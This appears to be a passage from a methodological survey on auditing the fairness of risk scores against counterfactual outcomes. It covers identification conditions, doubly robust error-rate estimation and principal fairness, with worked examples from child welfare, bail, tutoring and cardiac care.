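The claim about identification fails for a different reason. Suppose an unrecorded danger affects both the decision and the outcome, so no available record satisfies the criterion. A researcher could still estimate the effect of the decision on services and the effect of services on new reports, and combine the two, if investigations reduced new reports only by leading to services and if only the decision and chance determined which families got services. Pearl called this the front-door criterion, and *A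 Complete Generalized Adjustment Criterion* (2015) notes that it identifies some effects that adjustment cannot. Its conditions are unlikely to hold in a hotline study, because agencies give services to the families they think need them.

### When an institution might meet the condition

The condition is most believable when staff see only what the researcher sees. An official who decides benefit claims from a paper file and never meets the applicant has no private impression to act on. But the researcher needs the whole file, including any handwritten notes, which research datasets often leave out.

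A recorded risk score can also help. Mishler and colleagues argue that even with few other characteristics, unconfoundedness for Y(0) is plausible if the existing score "substantially drives decision making" or happens to predict Y(0) accurately. In the first case, little besides the score influences the decision. In the second, the score leaves little variation in Y(0) for private knowledge to predict. Both arguments weaken as the score leaves more of the decision or of Y(0) unexplained. If staff follow the score in 90% of cases, they may depart from it in the rest because they know something it does not reflect.

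Zezulka and Genin observe that when an algorithm makes every decision, unconfoundedness given the algorithm's inputs holds by design. A researcher who lacks some of those inputs can condition on the algorithm's score instead, provided that the decision depends on nothing else.

The difficulty is that most automated rules are fixed. Zezulka and Genin describe a model of an Austrian proposal for unemployment services in which people receive support if their risk score lies between a lower and an upper limit:

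D = 1 if l < S < h, and D = 0 otherwise

Such a rule violates positivity, as the county's fixed cut-off did. Unconfoundedness then holds but is useless, because the decision does not vary among people with the same record and so cannot be related to anything else about them.

Allowing staff to override the rule would restore positivity but might well break unconfoundedness. Suppose a hotline automatically investigates every family with a score above 0.5 unless a worker objects. Among high-scoring families, Y(0) would be recorded only for those a worker had judged safe, and their outcomes would be a poor guide to those of the other high-scoring families. A lottery among high-scoring families would avoid both problems by leaving some uninvestigated for reasons unrelated to their risk.

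Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases in which the decision is nearly certain, arguing that staff do not need a risk score for them. This is sensible for building a tool, but it limits the conclusion of a fairness audit to the remaining families. If the agency almost always investigates a certain allegation, and callers make that allegation more often about one group, the audit will cover a smaller share of that group.

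### Three agencies and their records

For the Allegheny County hotline, Coston and colleagues argue that unconfoundedness may be reasonable because the data "capture most of the information the call screeners use to make their decision". The best support for this claim is that the data include the workers' own ratings of risk and danger. These could block the path from a worker's impression to the decision, as in the example with 1,000 families. But the ratings are categories, and a worker may judge two calls with the same rating very differently. Capturing most of the information may also not be enough, because even a small amount of unrecorded information breaks the condition if workers use it and it predicts harm.

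Zezulka and Genin make a similar case for Swiss data on people who registered as unemployed in 2003. Caseworkers had discretion over whether to send someone to a programme such as a language course or vocational training. The researchers call unconfoundedness their strongest assumption. They support it with detailed employment histories, information about the individual caseworker, and the caseworker's rating of the client's employability on a three-point scale. The caseworker matters because some caseworkers may both favour certain programmes and give better advice, which would make the caseworker a common cause. The researchers also restricted the analysis to German-speaking cantons because assignment practices differ between language regions. The variables that make unconfoundedness plausible can include some that a risk score doesn't use. Here, the researchers used the caseworker information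 to estimate programme effects but left it out of the risk scores, which had to rely on what an office would know at registration.

It is unclear how much the employability rating adds. It averaged 1.93 across the sample, and programme averages ranged only from 1.83 to 1.98. Either caseworkers assigned people mostly on other grounds, or a three-point scale is too coarse to reflect the distinctions they made. Zezulka and Genin also cite research finding that Swiss assignments were as good as random. This is mildly reassuring, but they cite it to show that better targeting could improve results. Caseworkers who were poor at choosing the most effective programme for each person could still have favoured particular programmes for the people most likely to find work anyway.

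Zezulka and Genin cite a Danish job centre as a case where the assumption fails. For *We Would Never Write That Down* (2021), Petersen, Christensen and colleagues observed and interviewed seven caseworkers there during four weeks of visits spread over seven months. Danish law gave the caseworkers two main categories for people on cash benefits, group 2.2 for those ready to work and group 2.3 for those who first needed other help. The caseworkers found these too crude and, among themselves, divided both groups further into "light", "heavy", "good", "bad" and "best". A "heavy" 2.2 might be someone who smelled of alcohol at meetings or had been in the system for years.

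These labels affected decisions. A caseworker who ran a course on job skills invited only "the best 2.3's", because they were the most likely to become ready for work. Another was supposed to report a client for not making the two job applications a week that the law required, but thought a sanction would make her snap, so let her apply for fewer jobs. In the graph, U is the label, and it affects D. It probably also predicts Y, since the caseworkers used it to describe how close someone was to getting a job. A researcher comparing people within group 2.3 would find that those who took the course did better, but could not tell how much of the difference the course caused.

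The caseworkers kept the labels out of the files because clients have a right to read what their caseworkers write about them, a label might stick to someone whose behaviour had since changed, and outsiders might misunderstand it. Petersen and colleagues conclude that the labels could be documented but that the staff were unwilling to do so. Adding a field to the form might therefore not help, because caseworkers might leave it blank or enter something more polite. It is not known whether Swiss caseworkers or Pennsylvania call workers held back anything similar, but the Danish study is a reason to check before treating a recorded rating as a full account of what staff thought.

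### Why the data cannot confirm the condition

In the county with serious and mild records, unconfoundedness implied that half of the 300 investigated families with a serious record would have had a new report if they had not been investigated. But the true figure could be 20 or 80 percent, and every entry in the database would be the same. Khademi and colleagues note that observational data alone cannot verify or contradict unconfoundedness, and Coston and colleagues call it untestable.

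Researchers can check the condition indirectly if they are willing to make another assumption. One check uses a factor that changes decisions but is assumed to have no other connection to the outcome, such as how busy the hotline is. Suppose 100 calls with the same record arrive in quiet hours and 100 in busy hours, and 30 families in each set would have a new report if left alone. Suppose also that workers can sense which families these are. In quiet hours they investigate 50 families, including all 30 at risk, and none of the other 50 has a new report. In busy hours they have time to investigate only 20, all from the 30 at risk, and 10 of the other 80 have a new report. If workers had no private knowledge, the rate among uninvestigated families would be about 30 percent in both periods. A difference between the periods therefore suggests that workers are using information missing from the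 record.

Hernán and Robins describe the general form of this check. If the earlier factor is related to the outcome overall but not among people who received the same decision, the decision and the outcome have no unrecorded common cause. This conclusion requires a very large sample and the assumption that no effects cancel exactly. A failed check is harder to interpret, because calls in busy hours may come from families at different risk than calls at other times.

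Another check uses a negative control, an outcome that the decision could not have affected but that the suspected unrecorded causes would. For the hotline, this might be hospital treatment for injuries in the month before the call, if the county's data don't include it. If investigated children had more such injuries than uninvestigated children with the same record, workers were probably responding to something unrecorded. Finding no such difference would be evidence against unrecorded causes that show up as injuries, but little evidence against others, such as neglect.

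Coston and colleagues also compared the estimates of Y(0) with decisions that staff later made about the same families. If social workers judge risk competently, families whose children they removed from home should have the highest estimated risk, followed by those they offered services, those they only investigated, and those they never investigated. The estimates followed this order. This is evidence against a gross error, but an unrecorded common cause could have made the estimates too low for every investigated family without changing the order.

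Unconfoundedness is partly a claim about how staff make decisions, so researchers can also investigate it by watching staff work. The computer scientists working with the Danish job centre could tell from its database only that explanations were missing, because the most common recorded reason for someone leaving a category was "other" or a move to another category. They learned what the caseworkers were leaving out when they visited. Such fieldwork can show that staff act on unrecorded information, but researchers need outcome data to establish whether that information predicts anything the record does not.

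## Estimating error rates against counterfactual outcomes

If unconfoundedness for Y(0) and positivity hold, an institution's records are enough to estimate how often a score is wrong about what would happen without treatment. An error rate needs a yes-or-no prediction, so the auditor picks a cut-off. Let H = 1 if a person's score S is above it and H = 0 otherwise. Coston and colleagues and Mishler and colleagues take the usual definitions and replace Y with Y(0):

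Counterfactual false positive rate: cFPR(a) = P(H = 1 | Y(0) = 0, A = a)

Counterfactual false negative rate: cFNR(a) = P(H = 0 | Y(0) = 1, A = a)

At the hotline, cFPR is the share of families flagged as high risk among those that would have no new report if left alone. cFNR is the share not flagged among those that would have one. Counterfactual equalized odds requires both rates to be the same in every group, which in symbols is H ⊥ A | Y(0). Counterfactual calibration requires that, among people in each group who score s, a fraction s would have the outcome if untreated:

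P(Y(0) = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

A score can rarely satisfy both equalized odds and calibration when groups differ in risk, whether the auditor uses Y or Y(0). Mishler and colleagues prefer equalized odds because of its connection to decisions. It guarantees that people with the same Y(0) have the same chance of treatment in every group, provided that staff rely only on the flag and on other information that, among people with the same Y(0), is unrelated to both the flag and the group. The condition on other information is hard to meet when a call worker can hear the caller's voice. Calibration has the more modest advantage that a worker can read a score of 0.3 the same way for every family.

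### Counting families in fractions

Nobody can count these errors directly, because Y(0) is missing for every investigated family. Mishler and colleagues express them through μ0, the mean outcome among untreated people with a given record:

cFPR(a) = E[H(1 − μ0) | A = a] / E[1 − μ0 | A = a]

cFNR(a) = E[(1 − H)μ0 | A = a] / E[μ0 | A = a]

A family whose record gives μ0 = 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a family at risk and 0.7 of a family not at risk. This works because the record includes the score, so all families with the same record have the same H. Under unconfoundedness, their average Y(0) is μ0, so their average (1 − H)·Y(0) is (1 − H)·μ0.

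In the earlier county with 400 serious and 600 mild records, μ0 was 0.5 for serious records and 0.1 for mild ones. Suppose a score flags every family with a serious record and no others. There are 260 families at risk, 200 with serious records and 60 with mild ones. The score misses the 60 with mild records, so cFNR is 60/260, or 23 percent. It flags 200 of the other 740 families, so cFPR is 200/740, or 27 percent.

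An auditor who looked only at the 550 uninvestigated families would get very different error rates. The score missed 45 of the 95 that had a new report, or 47 percent, and flagged 50 of the other 455, or 11 percent. These rates are correct for uninvestigated families, but few of those families have serious records.

### Plug-in, weighted and doubly robust estimates

The calculation above is a plug-in estimate, meaning the researcher estimates μ0 from untreated people and puts that estimate into the formulas. Simple division is enough when there are only two kinds of record, but a thousand characteristics require a statistical model, and any error in the model carries over into the estimated error rates.

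Inverse-probability weighting uses a model of the propensity score π instead. Each untreated person counts as 1/(1 − π) people. The agency left one in four serious families alone, so each of these families counts as four, and their 50 new reports become 200. It left three in four mild families alone, so each of these counts as four thirds, and their 45 new reports become 60.

A doubly robust estimate uses both models. It starts with the predicted outcome and corrects it using the weighted prediction errors for untreated people:

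φ = μ0 + [(1 − D)/(1 − π)]·(Y − μ0)

The researcher then uses φ in place of μ0 in the formulas for cFPR and cFNR. For a treated person (D = 1), φ is the model's estimate of μ0.

The table shows each method's estimate of the number of serious families at risk, which is 200 under unconfoundedness. The wrong model of μ0 gives 0.3 instead of 0.5, and the wrong model of π gives 0.5 instead of 0.75.

| Model of μ0 | Model of π | Plug-in | Weighted | Doubly robust |
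|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong | Right | 120 | 200 | 200 |
| Right | Wrong | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 120 | 100 | 160 |

When only the model of μ0 is wrong, it predicts 30 new reports among the 100 uninvestigated serious families, but there were 50. Multiplying the shortfall of 20 by the weight of four gives a correction of 80, which raises the plug-in figure from 120 to 200. When only the model of π is wrong, the predictions are right on average, so the correction averages zero whatever the weights are.

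When the weight and the prediction are both wrong, the doubly robust estimate is wrong too, but by less than the other estimates, because the two errors multiply. Here the weight is half what it should be and the prediction is 0.2 too low, so the estimate is off by 400 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 40 families.

This multiplication of errors also helps when both models are roughly right, as flexible machine learning models tend to be. With 10,000 records, the sampling error of an average is around 1/√10,000, or 0.01. If each model is off by about 0.1, the product of their errors is also about 0.01, whereas a plug-in estimate could be off by 0.1. Mishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result. To get this benefit, researchers usually fit the models on one part of the data, compute the averages on another, then swap the parts and combine the results.

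Valid confidence intervals require more than double robustness. For their intervals, Mishler and colleagues assume that both models approach the truth as the data grow and that the product of the models' errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) makes the similar point, for fairness measures that do not involve potential outcomes, that an estimate can still converge to the right answer when one model stays wrong, but the usual interval may not be valid.

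None of these methods protects against an unrecorded common cause. In the table, a model of μ0 is "right" if it gives the correct rate of new reports among uninvestigated families. Suppose call workers sensed danger that the record omits, and 80 percent of the 300 investigated serious families would have had a new report if left alone. The true number at risk would be 240 + 50 = 290, but every method would still give 200 with both models right. More data and better algorithms would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

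Large weights can also push the estimated error rate for a small group below 0 or above 1. If the agency investigates 99 percent of families with a certain record, each uninvestigated family with that record has a weight of 100. Even in the simple county, φ is 2.5 for an uninvestigated serious family with a new report and −1.5 for one without a new report. These values average out in a large group, but they may not in a small one.

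Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, use weighted estimates that always stay between 0 and 1. They argue that hospitals often know which measurements guide treatment, while illness is hard to predict, so it is safer to rely on a model of π than on a model of illness. This is reasonable where doctors follow a protocol, but where they do not, the method has no second model to make up for errors in the model of π.

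### A tutoring score that passes the usual test

Two groups can have equal observed error rates but very different counterfactual ones. Mishler and colleagues show this with a hypothetical school district that uses a score to decide which pupils need tutors. Y = 1 means that a pupil fails. In the minority group, A = 0, 40 percent of pupils would fail without a tutor, and 60 percent of those pupils already have one. In the majority group, A = 1, 20 percent would fail without a tutor, and 40 percent of those already have one. The score has an observed false positive rate of 10 percent and an observed false negative rate of 20 percent in both groups.

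If tutoring always works, the results for 1,000 pupils in each group are:

| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail without a tutor | 400 | 200 |
| Had a tutor and passed | 240 | 80 |
| Flagged among those who passed (10%) | 24 | 8 |
| Had no tutor and failed | 160 | 120 |
| Flagged among those who failed (80%) | 128 | 96 |
| All flagged pupils who need a tutor | 152 (38%) | 104 (52%) |

The score rarely flags pupils who passed, including those who passed only because of their tutor. It therefore misses more of the needy pupils in the minority group, which had been getting more help. If the school gave tutors to exactly the pupils the score flags, the share of needy pupils with a tutor would fall from 60 to 38 percent in the minority group and rise from 40 to 52 percent in the majority group.

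The gap is smaller when tutoring is less effective. If tutoring works for a fraction q of the pupils who need it, the score identifies 0.8 − 0.42q of those pupils in the minority group and 0.8 − 0.28q in the majority group. These rates are equal only when q = 0, meaning the tutoring never works. When q is above about 0.48, the minority group would do worse under the score than under the school's existing practice.

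The example assumes that the score distinguishes needy pupils who had a tutor from needy pupils who did not. A score that predicts observed results very well might do this, if the record can be used to predict who is likely to get a tutor. A score that did not distinguish them would flag needy pupils at the same rate in both groups. If the observed false positive rates were also equal, the disparity would instead be among the pupils who do not need a tutor.

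### When observed parity carries over

Coston and colleagues worked out when a score or dataset that meets a fairness standard on observed outcomes also meets it on Y(0). Their simplest theorem is about base rates, the share of each group with the outcome. By consistency:

P(Y = 1 | a) = P(Y(0) = 1 | a) − [P(Y(0) = 1, D = 1 | a) − P(Y(1) = 1, D = 1 | a)]

The bracket is the share of the group for whom treatment prevented the outcome, minus the share for whom it caused the outcome. Two groups with the same observed rate have the same untreated rate if and only if their brackets are equal. Their brackets are equal if staff treat people with the same Y(0) alike in both groups, and if Y(1) and D have the same joint distribution in both. Coston and colleagues consider these conditions unlikely to hold in child welfare and criminal justice, where research suggests that people of some races are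 more likely to receive treatment at the same level of risk.

For equalized odds, the theorem again gives an exact balance condition, but it is harder to interpret. It holds if all of the following are true:

- The groups have the same base rates for both Y and Y(0).
- People with the same flag and the same Y(0) have the same chance of treatment in each group.
- Y(1), H and D have the same joint distribution in each group.

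If any of these conditions fails, parity can carry over only if the differences happen to cancel, and Coston and colleagues see no reason to expect that they will.

The theorems do not assume unconfoundedness, so they apply even when staff act on unrecorded information. But to check the balance condition, an auditor would need to know how many treated people had Y(0) = 1, which requires unconfoundedness or some substitute for it.

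Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases in which treatment reduced the risk of a bad outcome by 90 percent, and staff treated 71 percent of group A = 1 but 40 percent of group A = 0. They used generalised error rates, which average the score itself instead of a yes-or-no flag. At first, the score had a counterfactual false negative rate of 0.50 and a counterfactual false positive rate of 0.33 in both groups.

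A standard correction that equalised the observed rates then raised the counterfactual false negative rate to 0.58 for A = 1 and 0.64 for A = 0. This created a disparity that disadvantaged the group that staff already treated less often.

### Two models of the hotline

Coston and colleagues also compared two ways of building a score from the Allegheny County calls. They trained the standard model on all the calls to predict new reports. They trained the counterfactual model only on calls that the agency did not investigate, so it estimated μ0. Both were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and another random forest estimated π.

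The choice of test affected which model looked better. Against observed outcomes, the standard model ranked families more accurately and seemed well calibrated, while the counterfactual model seemed to overestimate risk. Among uninvestigated families, the two performed about equally well. Against doubly robust estimates of Y(0), the counterfactual model ranked families more accurately and was well calibrated, while the standard model underestimated risk.

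The counterfactual model also looked poorly calibrated by race when evaluated against observed outcomes, because the agency investigated Black families more often and investigations reduced new reports. When evaluated against the doubly robust estimates, it was well calibrated for both Black and white families, while the standard model underestimated risk for both.

The doubly robust comparison assumes unconfoundedness, and it also favours the counterfactual model. For an investigated family, φ is the model's estimate of risk, so only the outcomes of uninvestigated families can reveal the model's errors. If workers investigated families because of dangers missing from the record, the model and the benchmark would both underestimate risk and still agree.

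Tests that use later decisions by staff are therefore more informative. Coston and colleagues took models trained to predict new reports and tested how well they predicted placement, the removal of a child from the home, among investigated families. They used the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was placed than to one who was not. Guessing gives 0.50. The standard model's AUROC was 0.48 (95 percent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.49), and the counterfactual model's was 0.62 (0.61 to 0.63).

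The standard model probably made the same mistake as the pneumonia models made with asthma. It gave low scores to the kinds of families that investigations and services had helped.

The agency investigates about half of all calls. If it had chosen the half with the highest scores from the standard model, it would have included just over 50 percent of the cases that ended in placement, about as many as if it had chosen at random. With the counterfactual model's scores, it would have included 73 percent of those cases. The gap between the models was even larger for families that had accepted services.

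The standard model also failed the earlier comparison with social workers' later decisions. The counterfactual model's estimates followed the expected order, but the standard model rated more cases as high-risk among families the agency never investigated than among those whose children it placed outside the home.

Researchers can calculate these results without assuming unconfoundedness, because placements and services are on record. Interpreting them still requires assuming that social workers judge risk competently and that the same factors predict new reports and placements. If workers overestimated the danger in some families, a model that made the same mistake would do well on these tests. An AUROC of 0.62 is modest, and it measures only ranking. The study is good evidence that the standard model understates risk for families the agency helped, but much weaker evidence that the counterfactual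 model estimates the level of risk correctly for each race.

### Adjusting an existing score

Agencies often buy a score from a company and cannot change how it works. Mishler and colleagues instead adjust its output by adapting an earlier method for observed outcomes. The adjusted flag, H′, depends on four probabilities θ(a,h), each the chance that someone in group a whose original flag is h receives a high-risk flag after adjustment. Setting θ(a,0) = 0 and θ(a,1) = 1 in both groups leaves every flag unchanged.

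The new false positive rate is then:

cFPR′(a) = θ(a,0)·[1 − cFPR(a)] + θ(a,1)·cFPR(a)

Its false negative rate has a similar form. The method chooses the four probabilities that minimise the cost of errors:

w⁺·P(Y(0) = 0, H′ = 1) + w⁻·P(Y(0) = 1, H′ = 0)

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights the user gives to a false positive and a false negative. The user also sets the largest acceptable gap between groups in each error rate. The weighted error and the gaps are linear in the four probabilities, so this is a linear program, which computers solve easily. The original error rates come from doubly robust estimates. Researchers need detailed records to set up the adjustment, but the agency needs only each person's group and original flag to apply it.

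They tried this on COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, using records of 5,278 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. They counted defendants as released, D = 0, if they left jail within three days of arrest. The outcome was reoffending within two years. With equal costs and a maximum gap of five percentage points, the estimates were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
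|---|---|---|
| cFPR before | 43% | 24% |
| cFPR after | 39% | 42% |
| cFNR before | 30% | 53% |
| cFNR after | 36% | 41% |

The overall share of wrong flags rose only from 36 to 39 percent, but the method closed the gap by randomly changing 9 percent of the high-risk flags for Black defendants to low risk and 23 percent of the low-risk flags for white defendants to high risk. Most of the reduction in the false positive gap came from giving high-risk flags to more white defendants who would not reoffend, and anyone who lost a low-risk rating this way would have good reason to object.

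The estimates also assume that, among defendants with the same score, race, sex, age band, number of past crimes and grade of charge, release was unrelated to whether they would reoffend. Judges usually know much more about a defendant than these variables. Mishler and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration and avoid strong conclusions about COMPAS.

Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *FADE*, avoid the random changes by combining existing and new models into one score, with weights chosen for both fairness and accuracy. They report that this score is substantially fairer and more accurate than COMPAS. Both could improve because COMPAS was not the most accurate predictor of Y(0). They note that adjusting for the recorded characteristics may not remove all confounding, and they leave sensitivity analysis to future work.

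The adjustment can also satisfy counterfactual equalized odds with rules that would not help a call worker. Using the hotline data, Mishler and colleagues built a score that flagged the riskiest 25 percent of calls, after removing the roughly 20 percent that the agency was almost certain to investigate. The score was already nearly fair, with estimated gaps between groups of 2 percentage points in false positive rates and 9 in false negative rates. When they weighted false negatives more than twice as heavily as false positives, the adjustment flagged everyone. When they weighted false positives more than 1.5 times as heavily as false negatives, it flagged almost no one. Both rules meet the criterion because they give everyone, or almost everyone, the same flag. The adjustment uses only a person's group and a yes-or-no flag, so few other rules are possible.

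### Recent uses in medicine

Wastvedt and colleagues applied their weighted estimates to a COVID-19 score that a health system in the American Midwest had used to decide which patients to transfer to specialised hospitals. They grouped 3,519 patients by both race and age. Counterfactual error rates differed mostly between older and younger patients, and somewhat by race within each age group. Several groups were too small for precise estimates, and for younger Black patients they could not calculate a confidence interval for the false negative rate. In *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), they proposed borrowing information from other groups and from outside data that lack outcomes.

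Wastvedt and colleagues shuffle the group labels among patients many times and recalculate the gap each time to judge whether it could be due to chance. *FairLogue* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for such audits, defines error rates using the untreated outcome but presents the analysis as one of randomly assigned group identities. This mixes up the two meanings of counterfactual fairness. Shuffling labels leaves each patient's health record unchanged, so it cannot show what would have happened had the patient been of another race.

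*Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) applies the Fairlogue toolkit to models that predict bleeding in 12,850 people taking antidepressants and stroke in 11,160 people with an irregular heartbeat. False positive rates were low in every combination of race and gender. False negative rates varied more, but their confidence intervals overlapped. Souligne and Subbian conclude that most disparities were no larger than random group membership would produce. This is a finding about chance, and they do not specify in their methods section which treatment defines Y(0), so it is hard to judge whether ignorability is plausible.

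Audits usually compare groups chosen in advance. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, search for groups in which a score is poorly calibrated against doubly robust estimates of Y(0). Their method splits patients on the characteristic along which predicted and estimated risk differ most, then repeats the search within each part. In six models of death after a heart attack, age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure were consistently associated with differences in performance. In an ordinary hospital database, the search might also pick out patients whom doctors had treated because of unrecorded symptoms, even if the score was accurate for them.

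Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that hospitals often violate positivity by giving extra support to every patient above a certain risk score. They used a Michigan trial that randomly chose which of 1,518 discharged patients would get a follow-up phone call to test whether a new score was better than the hospital's existing one at predicting readmission without a call. Using only the patients who got no call, they needed a trial of more than 1,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the new score's advantage. They needed about 200 when they also included the patients who got a call and reweighted their data.

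## Fairness among people whom a decision would affect alike

Error rates judged against Y(0) treat two arrestees as alike if both would commit a crime when released, even if detention would stop only one of them. Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, proposed a finer comparison. Under their standard, principal fairness, the decision must be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same pair of potential outcomes:

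D ⊥ A | Y(0), Y(1)

Each pair of potential outcomes defines a principal stratum, a set of people whom the decision would affect in the same way. With two possible decisions and a yes-or-no outcome, there are four strata. The decision cannot move anyone from one stratum to another, because it only determines which of a person's two potential outcomes we observe.

### Four kinds of arrestee

Imai and Jiang's example is a judge who detains (D = 1) or releases (D = 0) each arrestee until the case is resolved. Y = 1 if the arrestee commits a new crime before then. In their invented data, two groups of 500 arrestees divide as follows:

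| Stratum | Y(0) | Y(1) | Detained in Group A | Detained in Group B | Rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1 | 1 | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Preventable | 1 | 0 | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 | 50% |
| Backlash | 0 | 1 | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 | 20% |

Dangerous arrestees would commit a crime whether detained or released, preventable arrestees only if released, and backlash arrestees only if detained. The judge detains the same share of each stratum in both groups, so the decisions satisfy principal fairness.

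The judge's decisions fail counterfactual equalized odds, which requires equal detention rates across groups among people with the same Y(0). The arrestees who would reoffend if released are the dangerous and the preventable. The judge detains 190 of these 290 people in Group A (66 percent) and 160 of 260 in Group B (62 percent). The rates differ because dangerous arrestees make up a larger share of these people in Group A, and the judge detains dangerous arrestees more often than preventable ones.

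Principal fairness does not require the judge to treat the strata sensibly. This judge detains 80 percent of the people whose crimes detention would not prevent and only half of those whose crimes it would prevent. The standard allows this because each rate is the same in both groups.

If nobody could commit a crime while detained, Y(1) would be 0 for everyone and the two standards would be equivalent. Imai and Jiang did not want to assume this, because they had found new crimes among detained arrestees in real bail data. They also acknowledge that the strata can reflect past discrimination, which may have made members of one group more likely to offend. One response is to compare only people in the same stratum who also share certain background characteristics. But a characteristic such as neighbourhood can be a proxy for race, and comparing only people from the same neighbourhood could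 then hide discrimination. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?*, a 2025 application of principal fairness to schools, notes that whether to compare only people who share such characteristics is not a statistical question.

### Why strong ignorability is not enough

In Group A, 60 percent of detained arrestees commit a new crime, against 40 percent of released ones. Detention appears to cause crime only because the judge detains so many dangerous people. Unconfoundedness can therefore hold only given a record detailed enough to account for the judge's choices. If the researcher has such a record and positivity holds, averaging over records gives the correct rates for the whole group, P(Y(0) = 1) = 290/500 = 0.58 and P(Y(1) = 1) = 210/500 = 0.42.

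These two figures do not determine the size of any stratum. If everyone who would offend when detained would also offend when released, 42 percent of the group would be dangerous, 16 percent preventable and none backlash. At the other extreme, nobody would be dangerous, 58 percent would be preventable and 42 percent backlash. The preventable share could be anything from 16 to 58 percent, and its true value is 28 percent (140 of 500).

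Neither more data of the same kind nor a randomised trial would narrow this range, because both show only one outcome per person. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, proved this for a related measure, the share of each group's "responders" that a policy reaches. Responders are people whose outcome an intervention would change from bad to good. Even when treatment is ignorable, neither that share nor the gap between groups is identifiable in general.

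A more informative record can narrow the range, because the same limits apply among people who share a record. If 90 percent of arrestees with a certain record would offend if released and 10 percent would offend if detained, then between 80 and 90 percent of them are preventable. The range is narrow because the record predicts both outcomes well.

In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) consider decision-makers who assign a loss to every combination of a decision and a set of potential outcomes. They prove that, under strong ignorability, data can always determine the difference in expected loss between two policies if and only if the loss is additive. An additive loss is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome, plus a part that the decision does not affect.

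A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient who would have lived than to fail to save one who would have died. This doctor's cost is not additive, and ranking two policies by it requires knowing both how many patients each policy kills and how many it saves. The data give only the difference between those numbers. Koch and Imai also show that when there are just two decisions, any additive cost ranks policies in the same order as some cost that ignores the outcome that did not occur. For a judge who can only detain or release, strong ignorability therefore never supports a ranking that requires both potential outcomes.

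### Assuming that detention never causes crime

Imai and Jiang fill the gap with an assumption called monotonicity:

Y(1) ≤ Y(0) for everyone

This rules out the backlash stratum. Anyone who would offend when detained must then be dangerous, anyone who would not offend when released must be safe, and everyone else is preventable. If m0 and m1 are a group's rates of new crime under release and detention, the three shares are:

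Dangerous: m1

Preventable: m0 − m1

Safe: 1 − m0

The detention rates can be calculated from the records. Detained arrestees who commit a crime are all dangerous, so dividing their number by the number of dangerous people gives the detention rate among the dangerous. Released arrestees who commit no crime are all safe, which gives the release rate among the safe. The detained people who are neither dangerous nor safe are preventable. This argument requires the decision to be independent of each potential outcome separately, given the record, but doesn't require it to be independent of the two jointly.

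Monotonicity is false in Imai and Jiang's own table, which makes it possible to see what a mistaken auditor would report. In Group A, the auditor would put the preventable share at 0.16 instead of 0.28. The estimated detention rates would be:

| Stratum | Group A | Group B | True rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 71% | 71% | 80% |
| Preventable | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Safe | 29% | 25% | 20% |

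The auditor would wrongly conclude that the judge detains safe people more often in Group A. The gap appears because the "safe" category now includes the backlash arrestees, whom the judge detains more often than the truly safe, and Group A has more of these arrestees. The gap is only four percentage points here, but having more cases would not remove it.

Imai and Jiang therefore offer a sensitivity analysis. The auditor chooses a ratio ξ, the number of backlash people for every preventable person with the same record, and recalculates the strata. If ξ is the same for all records in a group, the preventable share becomes:

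(m0 − m1)/(1 − ξ)

Setting ξ = 0 restores monotonicity. In Group A, increasing ξ from 0 to about 0.72 raises the preventable share from 0.16 to 0.58, its full range. The analysis requires independence from the pair of outcomes, because the auditor can no longer tell from a person's decision and outcome which stratum they belong to. It also does not determine which values of ξ are reasonable. In the example, the overall ratio is 60/140, or 0.43, in Group A and 40/160, or 0.25, in Group B, so an auditor who assumed one value for both groups would be wrong about at least one.

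Kallus and Zhou instead assume a limit on the share of people whom an intervention harms, and calculate the resulting range for each fairness measure. They tried this on a French trial that compared a public job training programme with a control group, with about 7,950 participants in total. The programme's average effect was only 2.3 percentage points, so responders might be rare, and allowing for even a few harmed people made the ranges wide. The most robust result was that a rule offering training to the people with the largest estimated effects would reach a smaller share of older responders than of younger ones, by as much as 10 percentage points. Monotonicity is fairly plausible for job training and much less so for surgery, though even a training course can keep someone from taking a job they would otherwise have found.

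### Bypass surgery and stents

For that reason, Zhang, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Fairness Assessment of Treatment Allocation with Electronic Health Records*, replaced monotonicity with a different assumption. They studied 21,213 patients with coronary artery disease at a New York hospital. Of these, 6,077 had bypass surgery (D = 1) and 15,136 had a less invasive procedure to open the artery from inside, known as PCI (D = 0). The outcome was a heart attack within a year. They assumed ignorability given the patient's record, and also that the two potential outcomes are independent of each other given that record:

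Y(0) ⊥ Y(1) | X

Multiplying the two estimated risks for each record then gives the share of patients in each stratum. The estimated percentages who had bypass surgery were:

| Would avoid a heart attack with | Men | Women | Other patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either procedure | 29.6 | 25.2 | 28.9 | 23.5 |
| Bypass only | 24.5 | 16.8 | 22.7 | 15.4 |
| PCI only | 26.5 | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.0 |
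| Neither | 34.0 | 32.7 | 35.3 | 26.6 |

The gaps between men and women were statistically significant in the first two rows, and the gaps by race were significant in every row except the third. The gap between men and women was widest among the patients who most needed a bypass.

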